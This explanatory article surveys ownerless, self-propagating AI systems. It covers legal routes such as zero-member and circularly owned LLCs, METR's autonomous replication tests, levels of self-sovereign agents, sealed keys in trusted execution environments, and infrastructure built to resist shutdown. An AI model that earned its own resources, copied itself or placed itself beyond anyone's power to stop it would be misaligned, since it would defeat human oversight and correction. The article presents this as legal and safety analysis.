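# Self-propagating AI systems that hold assets without a human owner

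## What it means for an AI system to control assets without a human owner

An ownerless AI system controls money or other assets, but no person or human-run organisation holds title to those assets (a right that a court would recognise) or can direct or stop the system. It would collect its own income and pay for its own computing. If it were also self-propagating, it would set up working copies of itself on other computers.

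Whether anything fits this description is disputed. Some legal scholars argue that company law in at least parts of the United States already makes it possible, and some computer scientists argue that the technical parts already exist. Others answer that there is always a person behind the software, even if that person is hard to find. The dispute is difficult to settle because software with nobody behind it can look the same from outside as software whose owner hides behind a shell company (a company with little or no business of its own).

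### Agents, companies and keys

An AI agent is software that takes actions as well as answering questions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with a degree of autonomy, using tools where needed. A typical agent combines a language model with a simpler program called scaffolding. In the setup described in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes the next action, and the scaffolding carries it out, for instance by running a command or opening a web page. The scaffolding then adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, and the cycle repeats. A human overseer watched this process in those tests, but it can run without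 one.

The word "agent" can mislead here because in law an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. AI agents usually have a principal too. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) observes that today's agents typically depend on computing and tools that a human operator provides. The claim about ownerless systems is that the software would keep running if the operator stopped being involved.

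A legal person is anything the law allows to have its own rights and duties, including human beings and companies. When a bakery company buys a van, the company owns the van, the shareholders own the company, and the directors decide how the van is used. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) calls legal personhood a convenient abstraction. It lets the law treat organisations as if they were individuals for many purposes, instead of inventing a separate way for each kind of organisation to sue or sign a contract.

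Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) states that nonhuman autonomous systems are not legal persons under current law, so a program cannot hold title by itself. The program may not need to hold title if a company does and the company's rules require it to do whatever the software decides. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) argues that the American limited liability company (LLC) is flexible enough to give software the powers to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, or something very close to them. The best-known version is the zero-member LLC, a company whose last member has left and whose operating agreement requires it to follow software's decisions.

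Holding money was long the practical obstacle for an AI system without an owner, because banks open accounts in the name of a person or an organisation and regulations require them to check who the customer is. Cryptocurrency doesn't require this check. A wallet is controlled with a private key, a very large secret number that any computer can generate in a moment. To pay, the holder uses the key to digitally sign an instruction to move a certain amount to a certain address. The computers on the network check that the signature is valid and that the same coins haven't already been spent, then add the payment to a shared ledger. They do not check who the payer is, or whether the payer is a person.

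A private key lets its holder move the asset itself, whatever a court has decided. A bank password does not give this kind of control, because a bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group, addressed the difference in guidance for the English courts in March 2026. DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) explains that knowing the password is not genuine control, because deleting an entry in the bank's ledger would not cancel the debt.

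Software that holds a key can buy only what somebody will sell for cryptocurrency, a condition that Bayern attached to the argument from the start. The key is also a number, which is easy to copy. The developer may have kept a copy, and nobody can tell from the ledger whether the software holds the only one.

### Title, control and benefit

In everyday speech, "owning" an asset usually means having title to it, factual control of it and the benefit from it. Factual control is the practical power to move or use an asset, whoever holds title. *Digital Assets* (2023), by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes factual control of a digital asset as the ability to exclude others or give them access, and to use the asset. Benefit means receiving the income or the sale price.

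A trustee holds legal title to property but not the benefit of it. An aunt who holds a flat on trust for her nephew is its legal owner and signs the lease, but the rent is for him. The Law Commission concludes that crypto-tokens can also be held on trust, with a custody firm holding a common pool of tokens for many customers.

A thief who copies a private key and empties the wallet controls the coins as fully as an honest buyer would, but the victim still legally owns them. Enforcing that ownership can be difficult. DLA Piper describes a 2026 English case, *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li*, in which the court struck out a claim in conversion, the traditional action for interference with someone's goods, because conversion covers only tangible things. Claimants have to bring other claims, such as unjust enrichment or breach of confidence.

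A nominee director controls a company only on paper. The nominee is listed in the company register and signs the documents, but somebody else gives the instructions and takes the profit.

Software could be in more than one of these positions. A program that holds a key has control without title, as the thief does, even if nothing was stolen. A program that officially runs a company but secretly takes instructions from its developer is closer to the nominee. Courts normally treat control as evidence of title, and the UKJT's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* lists helping to identify the owner among its purposes. Here that evidence may point to a program, which cannot be the owner.

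### The translation agent

In a hypothetical case, a programmer builds an agent that sells translations. Customers upload a document to a website and pay in cryptocurrency. The agent translates the text, sends it back, and pays the monthly bill for the rented server it runs on. The key to its wallet is stored in a file on that server. The hosting firm wants a contract with somebody, so the programmer also forms a small company, which rents the server and owns the web address. Two years later, the website still works, the wallet holds a fair sum, and nobody answers letters to the company.

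The company has title to the web address and probably to the money. The agent has factual control of the wallet. Who benefits is not visible from outside. Four questions help to take such a case apart:

1. Who supplied the first money and instructions?
2. Who can sign payments?
3. Who receives the profit?
4. Who can change or stop the system?

The answer to the first question is nearly always a person, since somebody wrote the code and paid for the first month. That person can be questioned and perhaps sued. Bayern thought that the designer of an unreasonably dangerous system could be liable for negligence. However, identifying who started the system does not establish who controls it now.

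Some wallets need several keyholders to approve a payment, as DLA Piper notes. Others run on smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that fix when and how assets can move. The translation agent might hold one of three keys and be unable to buy anything alone. Or it might sign every payment for two years while the programmer keeps a spare key and never uses it.

Profit can also reach a person who never uses the agent's wallet. Qu and colleagues sketch a design in which each agent keeps a private wallet and passes part of any surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. A cruder method would be for a developer who owns the hosting firm to take the profit as rent, for example by charging the agent ten times the going rate for its server.

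The fourth question covers people whom nobody would call owners. The hosting firm can switch off the server. If the agent rents its language model from an AI company, that company can cut off its access or replace the model. On the strict definition, then, an agent on one rented server is not ownerless even if its maker has vanished, because a firm run by people can still stop it.

### Four meanings of "no human owner"

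Saying that the translation agent has no human owner could mean that it has no legal owner. Perhaps the company has no members left, or there never was a company and no court would award the coins to anyone. Settling this requires legal argument and documents such as the registration, the operating agreement, and the statute under which the programmer formed the company. Watching the software at work helps very little. The answer also doesn't reveal much about who has control, since a programmer who resigned from the company may have kept the key.

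A different claim is that nobody can find the owner, which depends on the search as well as the system. Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) notes that privacy-oriented systems can conceal transaction details or a controller's identity, which limits what anyone can prove without the controller's cooperation. Bitcoin's creator, who wrote as Satoshi Nakamoto, was still unidentified when Bayern was writing, years after the software's release, and nobody took that to mean that Bitcoin had no human author. Payment records, hosting invoices, and identity checks at an exchange where somebody turned coins into dollars can help trace an owner, but if they don't lead to one, whether the system has an owner remains an open question.

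An owner can also lose control of the system. The programmer still owns the company but cannot get into the server, or the agent has moved its funds to a wallet whose key the programmer never had. Technical evidence matters most here, such as who has administrator access and what happened when the owner tried to shut the system down. The owner's word is weak evidence, because a person facing a lawsuit or a tax bill has a strong incentive to claim they lost control.

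Finally, the owner may have died or walked away. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that keeps running after its operator loses interest or disappears. When an owner dies, the property normally passes to heirs, so it still has an owner, though the heirs may not know it exists. An owner who walked away can often regain control if the password still works. The relevant evidence is about the owner, such as a death certificate or the dates of the last login and last withdrawal. A long period of inactivity is equally consistent with an abandoned system and an owner who is waiting.

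None of the four is enough to make a system ownerless in the strict sense. The system must have no legal owner and must no longer be under anyone's control, including that of people the programmer never met.

### Where the idea came from

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation, pictured as a machine with artificial intelligence, that buys back all its own shares until it has no owners. Bayern extended this thought experiment in 2014, arguing that Bitcoin lets software control wealth "in its own right" in a functional sense. Bayern's main example is a program that people might class as a computer virus if it didn't do something useful, such as storing backup copies. Customers pay the program in bitcoins, which it spends on storage and processing. A post on a Bitcoin forum in December 2011 had already described a storage service of this kind, but Bayern also imagined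 the software paying people to restock vending machines.

Bayern suggested that someone might build such a business and give up the profit out of technical curiosity, or because they prefer a service that only covers its costs. The essay treats the prospect mostly as useful and as something company law could accommodate.

By 2023 the same combination looked more like a hazard. Kinniment and colleagues at METR, an AI-testing organisation, named it "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy more computing power, install itself on new machines, improve itself, and change strategy when one fails. They tested four agents, built on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, on twelve tasks that included creating a Bitcoin wallet and setting up a language model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Those results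 are now out of date, but the definition stayed in use. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) treats self-replication as part of this ability and as an essential step towards an AI that gets out of control.

Self-copying and holding assets are separate abilities. A computer worm spreads from machine to machine but owns nothing, while trading software moves large sums through accounts in the names of people and firms without copying itself. Qu and colleagues therefore put earning and copying at different stages of development. An agent that pays for its own computing on a single host stops when the host shuts it down, however much money it has. Copies without money must run on computers that somebody donates or that they use without permission.

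Holding assets and self-copying reinforce each other. A system can use its earnings to rent another server, the copy on that server can earn more, and no single hosting firm can end the operation. Kinniment and colleagues worried that a system with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies could pay for faster computing, train more capable successors, or commit ordinary crimes such as blackmail on a very large scale. Copying also makes ownership harder to determine. If the translation agent starts ten more, each with its own key, the four questions must be answered separately for each agent, and the person who can stop the first may have no power over the rest.

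## The case that company law already allows it

Shawn Bayern argues that the programmer in the translation example could leave the company and let the agent run it, at least in some American states. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible* (Bayern, 2019) gives the fullest defence of this argument. The claim covers only ordinary private-law powers, and Bayern treats constitutional rights such as free speech separately.

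### The zero-member LLC in four steps

An LLC's owners are its members. Its operating agreement is the private contract that governs how it makes decisions, and American statutes let the members write almost any arrangement into it. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. One person, the founder, files the formation papers with a state and becomes the LLC's only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does what a particular piece of software determines, within any limits the agreement sets.
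3. The founder transfers to the company the machines the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The first and third steps are routine, although lawyers once regarded even the one-owner company as a loophole. The second works because contracts can already bind a business to a computer's output. A business may agree to pay its owners according to a formula that only a computer works out, and it owes them the money even if no human follows the calculation. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues call the general version the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", under which an agreement can make a software decision the company's own act if a court can verify what the software decided. The software doesn't have to be intelligent, and a simple program that resells cloud storage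 would do.

Lauren Scholz's work on algorithmic contracts suggests one objection to this step: an agreement to follow a program's output, whatever it is, may be too vague to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a worried founder can add detail.

The fourth step is the disputed one, and it also affects who receives the company's profits. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* notes that, under the model statute many states follow, distributions go by default in equal shares to "members and dissociated members". A founder who has left, and so no longer has a vote, may therefore still have a claim on the profits unless the operating agreement removes it.

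The finished company still has to obey the law. It needs an address where people can serve legal papers, and if it ignores a lawsuit, the court can find against it. Bayern suggests the founder could put a lawyer on retainer from the start, with authority only to defend the company against lawsuits. The state can also bring proceedings to dissolve the company, as with any LLC.

### The dissolution rule

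The main legal obstacle is that many American statutes dissolve a company that goes too long without members. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text on which more than twenty states had based their laws by 2019, dissolves an LLC after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

The 90 days allow for ordinary gaps in membership. Bayern gives the example of an LLC that holds a family's assets. Both parents have died, and the operating agreement gives the children 30 days to decide whether to join. The company has no members during those 30 days, but nobody would want it to collapse.

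Bayern's way around the 90-day rule depends on the difference between mandatory and default rules. A mandatory rule binds every company, while a default rule applies unless the operating agreement changes it. The uniform act's list of mandatory rules includes dissolution by court order in cases such as fraud, but not the 90-day rule. Bayern concludes that an operating agreement can lengthen the period or remove it. An official comment from 2013 supports this reading, since it describes the section on dissolution as default rules, except for the parts on courts and state administrators.

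New York's statute allows an LLC to go without members for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia sets no default time limit and lets people form an LLC before it has any members.

A dissolved company continues to exist during a phase called winding up, in which it sells its assets and pays its debts. This phase can last for years, and people who are not members can run it. Bayern suggests that software could run it too. This is a weaker route, because winding up is supposed to end, and Bayern and colleagues themselves ask how far a company in that phase could make new contracts.

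### Companies that own each other

A second method avoids the dissolution rule. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives both an operating agreement that defers to the software. A then becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder leaves both. Each company still has one member, so the 90-day period never starts. Statutes on traditional corporations typically stop a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its parent, because managers could use circular holdings to keep themselves in power. Bayern finds no such bar in the typical LLC statute.

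Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 members to approve any change. Twenty of them receive a little extra for promising to always vote no, so a proposal can never get more than 980 votes. A simpler version needs only four sympathisers, who agree that nobody may interfere with the software unless all four consent.

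These arrangements show how little power an LLC's members need to have, but they don't produce a strictly ownerless system, because four friends can change their minds together. Any member may also be able to ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, although Bayern notes that courts rarely agree.

As a last resort, Bayern suggests that a founder could organise a memberless company and give the state a false member's name, since operating agreements are private. That may well work, but it is evidence about enforcement, not about what the law permits. With a false name, the public filing for a company run by software could look exactly like an ordinary company's.

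### Why one permissive state could be enough

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts decide questions about a company's internal organisation under the law of the state where it was formed. The Supreme Court described the principle in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) as the view that "only one State should have the authority to regulate a corporation's internal affairs". If Virginia's courts accepted an LLC with no members, and that LLC then bought a warehouse in Ohio, an Ohio court would ordinarily apply Virginia law to decide whether the company needed a member. A founder therefore needs only one state whose law allows the structure.

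Courts have applied the internal affairs doctrine broadly. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes the 1987 case *McDermott v. Lewis*, which involved a Panamanian company with a Delaware subsidiary. Delaware's statute would have stopped the subsidiary from voting its shares in the parent, but the Delaware Supreme Court applied Panamanian law and allowed the votes.

The doctrine doesn't protect a company from other kinds of law. An Ohio court would still apply Ohio's law to an accident in the warehouse, and a bank would still have to check its customer. An LLC is also supposed to register before doing business in another state. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law* observes that companies often neglect this, and that the usual penalty is only being unable to sue in that state's courts until they register.

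### The United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland

In a 2017 paper, Bayern and five co-authors looked for similar openings in three European legal systems. They found some, but each was narrower than the American one.

In the United Kingdom, an ordinary company must have at least one human director, so software cannot run one alone. A limited liability partnership (LLP) is more promising because it has no board, its members can be companies, and the members' agreement is private. Two companies could form an LLP and agree that it will act as the software decides. If they are UK companies, however, each still needs a human director.

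The bolder plan is for both members to leave the LLP at the same time. A member who knowingly carries on alone for more than six months becomes personally liable, but if both have left, the rule applies to nobody. No provision automatically liquidates the partnership. Bayern and colleagues still thought the result "unlikely to be stable". A creditor could ask a court to wind the partnership up, and it could not file valid accounts because members must authenticate them. The registrar could eventually strike it off.

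German lawyers have argued about the memberless company, or *Kein-Mann-GmbH* ("no-man company"), since 1915, when Max Hachenburg published an article on it. Nobody can form one directly, but an existing company might lose its last member by buying back its own shares or inheriting them. Hachenburg thought the company could then continue indefinitely, but the prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution.

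One of the main German objections to a company without members is that it has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that software could make those decisions. This answers the theoretical objection better than it satisfies the statute, which allows only human beings to be directors.

Swiss law almost completely rules out using an ordinary company to hold assets for an AI system without a human owner. A stock corporation needs at least one shareholder and one human director, and it can't own all its own shares, even through a subsidiary. A foundation has no members, because it is a fund dedicated to a purpose. It could hold an autonomous system that served the public, but it would be under permanent state supervision and need a human board, which the government requires to have at least three people. The humans on a Swiss board could let software make the decisions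 in practice, though they might be personally liable for the results.

In all three countries, the rules that require a human director or a human signature are a bigger obstacle than the rule about members. Bayern finds no binding equivalent in American LLC law.

### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer made the most detailed objections, first in blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). One of his objections is that a company with no members is no longer an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons".

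Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute expressly allows periods without members. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts the model acts, also tells its drafters not to put substantive rules in definitions. These points refute the idea that an LLC ceases to exist the moment its last member leaves, but they give less support to the claim that it can remain without members permanently. A judge could accept everything Bayern says about New York's text and still hold that "such other period" means a limited period in which someone is expected to find a new member.

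Bayern's argument is stronger under the uniform act, because the act's own comment describes the 90-day rule as a default. LoPucki agrees with Bayern that software can control a company, but calls it "questionable" to read either statute as letting a company continue without members.

Scherer also argues that the statutes assume human managers, because they describe LLCs as managed by members or by managers, and New York's refers to a manager as "him or her". Bayern's answer is convincing here. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as any company that isn't manager-managed, so the label doesn't require the company to have members. Companies have managed other companies for decades. Legislatures also often use "his or her" in provisions that plainly cover corporations, so the pronouns are poor evidence that anyone decided to exclude software.

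The broadest objection is that the result is absurd and courts would refuse to reach it, whatever the text allows. Bayern answers by asking how the question would come before a judge. Suppose a company controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours find out that a robot runs the company. It isn't clear what legal wrong they have suffered. If the court cancelled the sale, the seller might recover a more valuable house, and somebody would have to decide who got the original payment back.

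The example is a good argument against undoing past sales, but a court could instead leave the sale alone and order the company to wind up from that day. Neighbours may have no right to ask for this, but an unpaid creditor or the state might, and Bayern accepts that the state can seek dissolution. The objection therefore still gives some reason to doubt that such a company would last once a determined opponent with standing found it, though little reason to think its contracts would be worthless.

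Bayern also replies that there is no obvious line between the LLCs a ban should cover and those it should not. Everyone accepts an LLC with one human member, and that member could promise by contract never to interfere with the software. In practice, the company would then behave much like one with no members. This makes a ban hard to write, but it also means that the zero-member LLC adds less. The two kinds of company are still quite different in terms of ownership, because a human member can break the promise and a court can order them to act.

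The objections are weaker against the two-company method than against the zero-member LLC. Scherer's points about missing members don't apply, since each company has a member, and LoPucki accepts that the method works. The only remaining objection is the general argument from absurdity.

The case for legality rests on a reading of statutes that no judge has tested, and a court could reject it. In a 2019 essay, Bayern predicts at length what courts would do but cites no judgment on a memberless company run by software. As of 2017, Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over their UK techniques.

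*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states had recently changed their business law to accommodate businesses operated entirely through computer code. Bayern cites a Vermont law under which a company "may provide for its governance, in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". These laws are evidence against the claim that control by software is absurd. They don't settle whether a company can have no members, because software can govern a company that people own.

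Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, starts from property law, which can give abandoned property to a new owner when nobody can trace the old one. Fagan argues that AI systems able to copy themselves and earn independently complicate those rules. The rules would matter if a court refused to recognise a memberless company, because its assets would then need an owner. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, compare fictional legal personhood with legal identity as ways for the law to treat AI. They ask what the law should become, whereas Bayern's claim is about current statutes.

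### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, saw Bayern's method as a threat. LoPucki uses "algorithmic entity" to mean a legal entity controlled by an algorithm, with no human in control. A human may have written the algorithm, but the term applies only if that person can no longer modify it.

LoPucki thought the problem went well beyond LLCs. Bayern had considered an autonomous corporation impossible because corporations need a board of human directors. LoPucki noticed that Delaware's statute lets a corporation's certificate of incorporation provide otherwise, and tested the point by forming BA 230 Corporation, which has no board and whose certificate puts an LLC in charge. Delaware accepted the filing. This is better evidence than argument alone, but it doesn't settle what would happen in a dispute.

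Bayern saw little harm in experimenting with such entities, because one willing person can already lend software a company and so let it do nearly everything these entities could do. LoPucki replied that removing the person removes a restraint. Even a ruthless human controller has some limits, and may fear prison or the disapproval of family and friends. Software has no body to imprison, and in LoPucki's view it would lack sympathy unless somebody programmed it in.

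LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over businesses run by people. A program that locks people's files and demands a ransom, for example, can collect bitcoin without a company, but it can't easily lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. A false human identity would require fraud and might be exposed at any time. A company gives the program a lawful identity that other businesses are used to dealing with, and the program can hire different people to appear on its behalf.

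Copying adds to the danger. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of adopting a ban. If an entity had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65%. A human criminal could also form ten companies, but a court might treat them as one because the same person controlled them all.

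The argument about crime is plausible but incomplete. LoPucki describes motives and opportunities but gives no example of an algorithmic entity committing a crime. The people such an entity hired could still fear prison, and some might go to the police. Bayern argued in 2014 that software with an LLC would be easier to hold to account than software without one, because a victim could sue the company and a court could order payment from its assets. A program that commits crimes might therefore do better without a company until it needs to spend the money.

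LoPucki argues that reform would fail, however capable the software is, because governments compete for company formations, a rivalry LoPucki calls "charter competition". Governments charge fees for forming companies, and some rely heavily on the income. In 2004 such fees and related taxes made up 27% of Delaware's budget. A founder can form a company in one place and do business under that place's law almost anywhere else, so a state that imposed strict rules would lose customers to governments with looser ones. Bayern had written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC acts if they disliked the zero-member company. LoPucki thought few would want to, and that it would make little difference if they did.

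LoPucki listed four changes that would be necessary:

- Governments would regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them.
- The law would prohibit algorithms from controlling legal entities.
- Every entity would have to disclose its beneficial owners, the living people who ultimately own or control it.
- Countries would automate their cooperation so that investigators could trace international payments in real time.

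LoPucki doubted that governments would manage this in time, and concluded that effective reform required them to stop competing to sell charters.

That conclusion is probably too pessimistic about the competition, because governments sometimes tighten company law even when their rivals don't. LoPucki noted in 2018 that European Union countries had already begun to require disclosure of beneficial owners, which would be unexpected if governments were competing only to attract customers. The UK Parliament voted in 2015 to restrict the use of companies as directors, although the change was not yet in force when Bayern and colleagues described it.

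A rule requiring a human director may still achieve less than its drafters hope. LoPucki describes a trade in nominee directors, two of whom each held more than four thousand directorships. Under their contracts, an "authorized person" typically sends them instructions, and the client can dismiss them without giving a reason. A company could meet the requirement by hiring a nominee, who might never learn that software had written the instructions.

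## The case that the technical parts already exist

A company that follows software's decisions stops working when the software does, and the translation agent runs only because somebody wrote working code and pays for a server. Qu and colleagues argue that an AI system could soon keep itself running without that person, because the mechanisms it would need already exist separately in cryptocurrency wallets, cloud services and agent software. They do not claim that anyone has built a complete system.

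### Four properties and four levels

A self-sovereign agent, in their definition, is a persistent AI system that obtains and spends what it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts online without continuing human participation. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it runs programs and uses online services without a human supervising in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to continue without a fixed human sponsor.
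- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself on other computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

None of these properties concerns ownership, so a self-sovereign agent could still have an owner. A developer could legally own every coin the agent earns, as long as the agent doesn't need the developer to do anything. Persistence also doesn't require that nobody can stop the system. An agent with copies at five hosting firms might count as persistent even though the firms could shut it down by acting together.

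Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and divide it into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold funds and earn at least as much as it spends | The host shuts down its machine, or a platform closes an account it needs |
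| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones start, or changing conditions end its income |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own code and strategy as well | No single party, though a lasting loss of income, a bad update or joint action by many hosts could |

The translation agent would be at level 2 if its fees covered its costs. Some existing agents hold their own wallets, but most depend on one source of income, typically the sale of a meme coin (a token people buy mainly as a joke or gamble). A change in one platform's rules could end that income.

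### Earning, copying and adapting

Three loops would keep a self-sovereign agent running. In the earning loop, the agent sells work, receives payment in its wallet, and spends the money on its language model, tools and servers. It also keeps a reserve for periods when it earns less. People have already used agents to freelance, publish and trade.

The copying loop starts when the agent has saved enough to pay for another server. It installs its program there, and the new copy runs independently, earns its own money and may copy itself in turn. Qu and colleagues distinguish this from scaling, in which one operation adds capacity. Losing any single copy no longer ends the system, which continues as long as new copies start faster than anyone can remove them.

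In the adapting loop, the agent monitors its profits, failures and account bans. When results worsen, it proposes a change, tests it away from the live system, and installs it. If the change makes things worse, the agent restores the earlier version.

Qu and colleagues analyze only agents that adapt their methods but keep the main goal a developer gave them, such as making money or staying in operation. They leave agents that rewrite their own goals as an open problem. So even at level 4, a person chose the agent's main goal, although that person may no longer be able to change it.

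### Who gets the copies' money

There are three ways to arrange the wallets of a developer and an agent's copies. With independent wallets, each copy controls its own key and keeps all its revenue, and the developer neither directs the copies nor profits from them. With a shared wallet, every copy pays into and draws from one wallet that the developer set up. In the two-wallet design mentioned earlier, each copy sends a share of whatever its private wallet holds above a threshold to the wallet it shares with the developer, which Qu and colleagues compare to taxation. With a threshold of $1,000 and a share of half, a copy holding $1,400 would send $200.

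With the shared wallet, the system clearly still has a human owner. The developer can withdraw the money at any time, and copies that can't pay for servers will stop. The two-wallet design gives the developer less control because they can't access the private wallets, but a regular income from the business is strong evidence that the developer is its beneficial owner. Only independent wallets could leave the system without an owner, and only if the developer kept no copy of any key.

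Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If they are right, the earliest self-sovereign agents will probably have human owners.

### A key that the deployer cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep the developer from ever having a copy of the agent's key. It is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. Intel, ARM and AMD make versions, and Nvidia has extended the technique to the graphics chips that run AI models.

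The translation agent's key is in an ordinary file, which the programmer or an administrator at the hosting firm could copy. Inside a TEE, the program can generate the key itself after it starts. The wallet's address and signed payments leave the sealed area, but the private key does not. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract its key or sign in its place.

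Outsiders can't look inside the TEE to check this, so they rely on remote attestation, a signed statement about which program is running there. The statement includes a hash, a short code calculated from the program. Changing even one line of the program would produce a different hash. If the developer has published the source code, a customer can build the program, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the statement. A match is good evidence that the TEE is running that exact program. If the source code also shows that the program creates its key inside the TEE and has no way to export it, the customer has good reason to think that nobody else holds the key.

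Attestation doesn't establish who controls the program. The code might obey any message signed by a particular person, and the hash would still match. The hash also doesn't identify who receives the profits. If a language model on another company's computers makes the program's decisions, the attestation doesn't cover that model.

### What a sealed agent still depends on

A TEE reduces the need to trust the developer, but an agent inside one still depends on several other parties, including the chip maker. Customers rely on the maker's security design when they accept an attestation, and a flaw in the chip could expose the key.

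The host cannot read the sealed program but can still switch off the machine. The host could end the agent without finding out what the agent did or how much money it had.

Many agents also need a model supplier. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying agents on decentralised systems and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. A developer at a gaming studio told them that most current agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or their access to outside services. An agent can avoid depending on a model company by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, but it then has to find and pay for powerful enough hardware.

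Software updates are the hardest dependency to reconcile with having no owner. Anyone who can install a repair may also be able to install a program that gives them the system's money. One developer told Hu and colleagues that their system can give control of updates to a single keyholder, a group of keyholders, or a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote through a blockchain. People could be in control under any of these options. The same developer had added an automatic kill switch to Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents create new agents. A system that accepts no updates avoids this kind of control, but nobody can repair it.

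### Payments without a person at the till

An agent that holds money also needs sellers that will deal with software. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe two standards that help. The first, x402, lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers try to keep their value steady, usually at one dollar. A consortium of payment companies introduced the second, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for agent-led payments, including those in cryptocurrency.

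Qu and colleagues use both standards to illustrate how software could pay without a person approving each purchase. Some businesses already sell access to language models and servers for cryptocurrency. The platform RentaHuman lets agents hire people for physical tasks, much as Bayern imagined software paying people to restock vending machines.

An agent's ability to pay does not show that it has no owner. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) distinguishes delegated execution, in which software acts under authority someone has given it, from autonomous signing, in which software authorises transactions itself. A shopping assistant that spends its user's money has a principal, even if the user never looks at the individual purchases. An agent that signs with its own sealed key could buy from the same shops and might have no principal.

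Stablecoins also give a company power over the agent's money. Marino and Juels note that issuers can block particular addresses and freeze or confiscate the tokens there. Normally whoever holds an asset's private key can move it, but an agent with the only copy of its key could still lose the use of its savings if the issuer blocked its address. Criminals still launder money through stablecoins, so issuers don't catch everyone.

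### Sovereign agents

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) focuses more on who could stop an agent than on whether it can support itself. It defines "sovereignty" narrowly, to mean that no single party can in practice shut the system down. An agent's sovereignty comes from the infrastructure it runs on. A program on an ordinary cloud server is autonomous but not sovereign, because the cloud company can shut it down. The same program becomes partly sovereign if it runs in TEEs on a decentralised computing network, where many independent owners rent out their machines and software matches them with customers.

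A sovereign agent doesn't have to be intelligent. A program that follows a few rigid rules could be harder to stop than a very capable agent on a single company's servers if the program runs on systems that better resist interference. Hu and Rong call this resistance "infrastructural hardness".

Responsibility is spread across the same infrastructure. The cable company carries data without checking its purpose, and the computers that run the blockchain process any valid transaction. The machine's owner cannot see the program inside the TEE, and the chip maker designed the TEE so that even the chip maker can't open it remotely. The agent made the decision, but it is not a legal person. Each company or operator can reasonably say that it did not choose what the agent did.

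Having no one to hold responsible for a system is a separate problem from being unable to stop it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, call the first an "accountability gap", where no responsible person can be identified. In an "incapacitation gap", authorities can identify the responsible person but cannot change the system by acting against them. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running. Conversely, the operator of an anonymous agent on a single cloud server could be hard to find even though the machine is easy to switch off.

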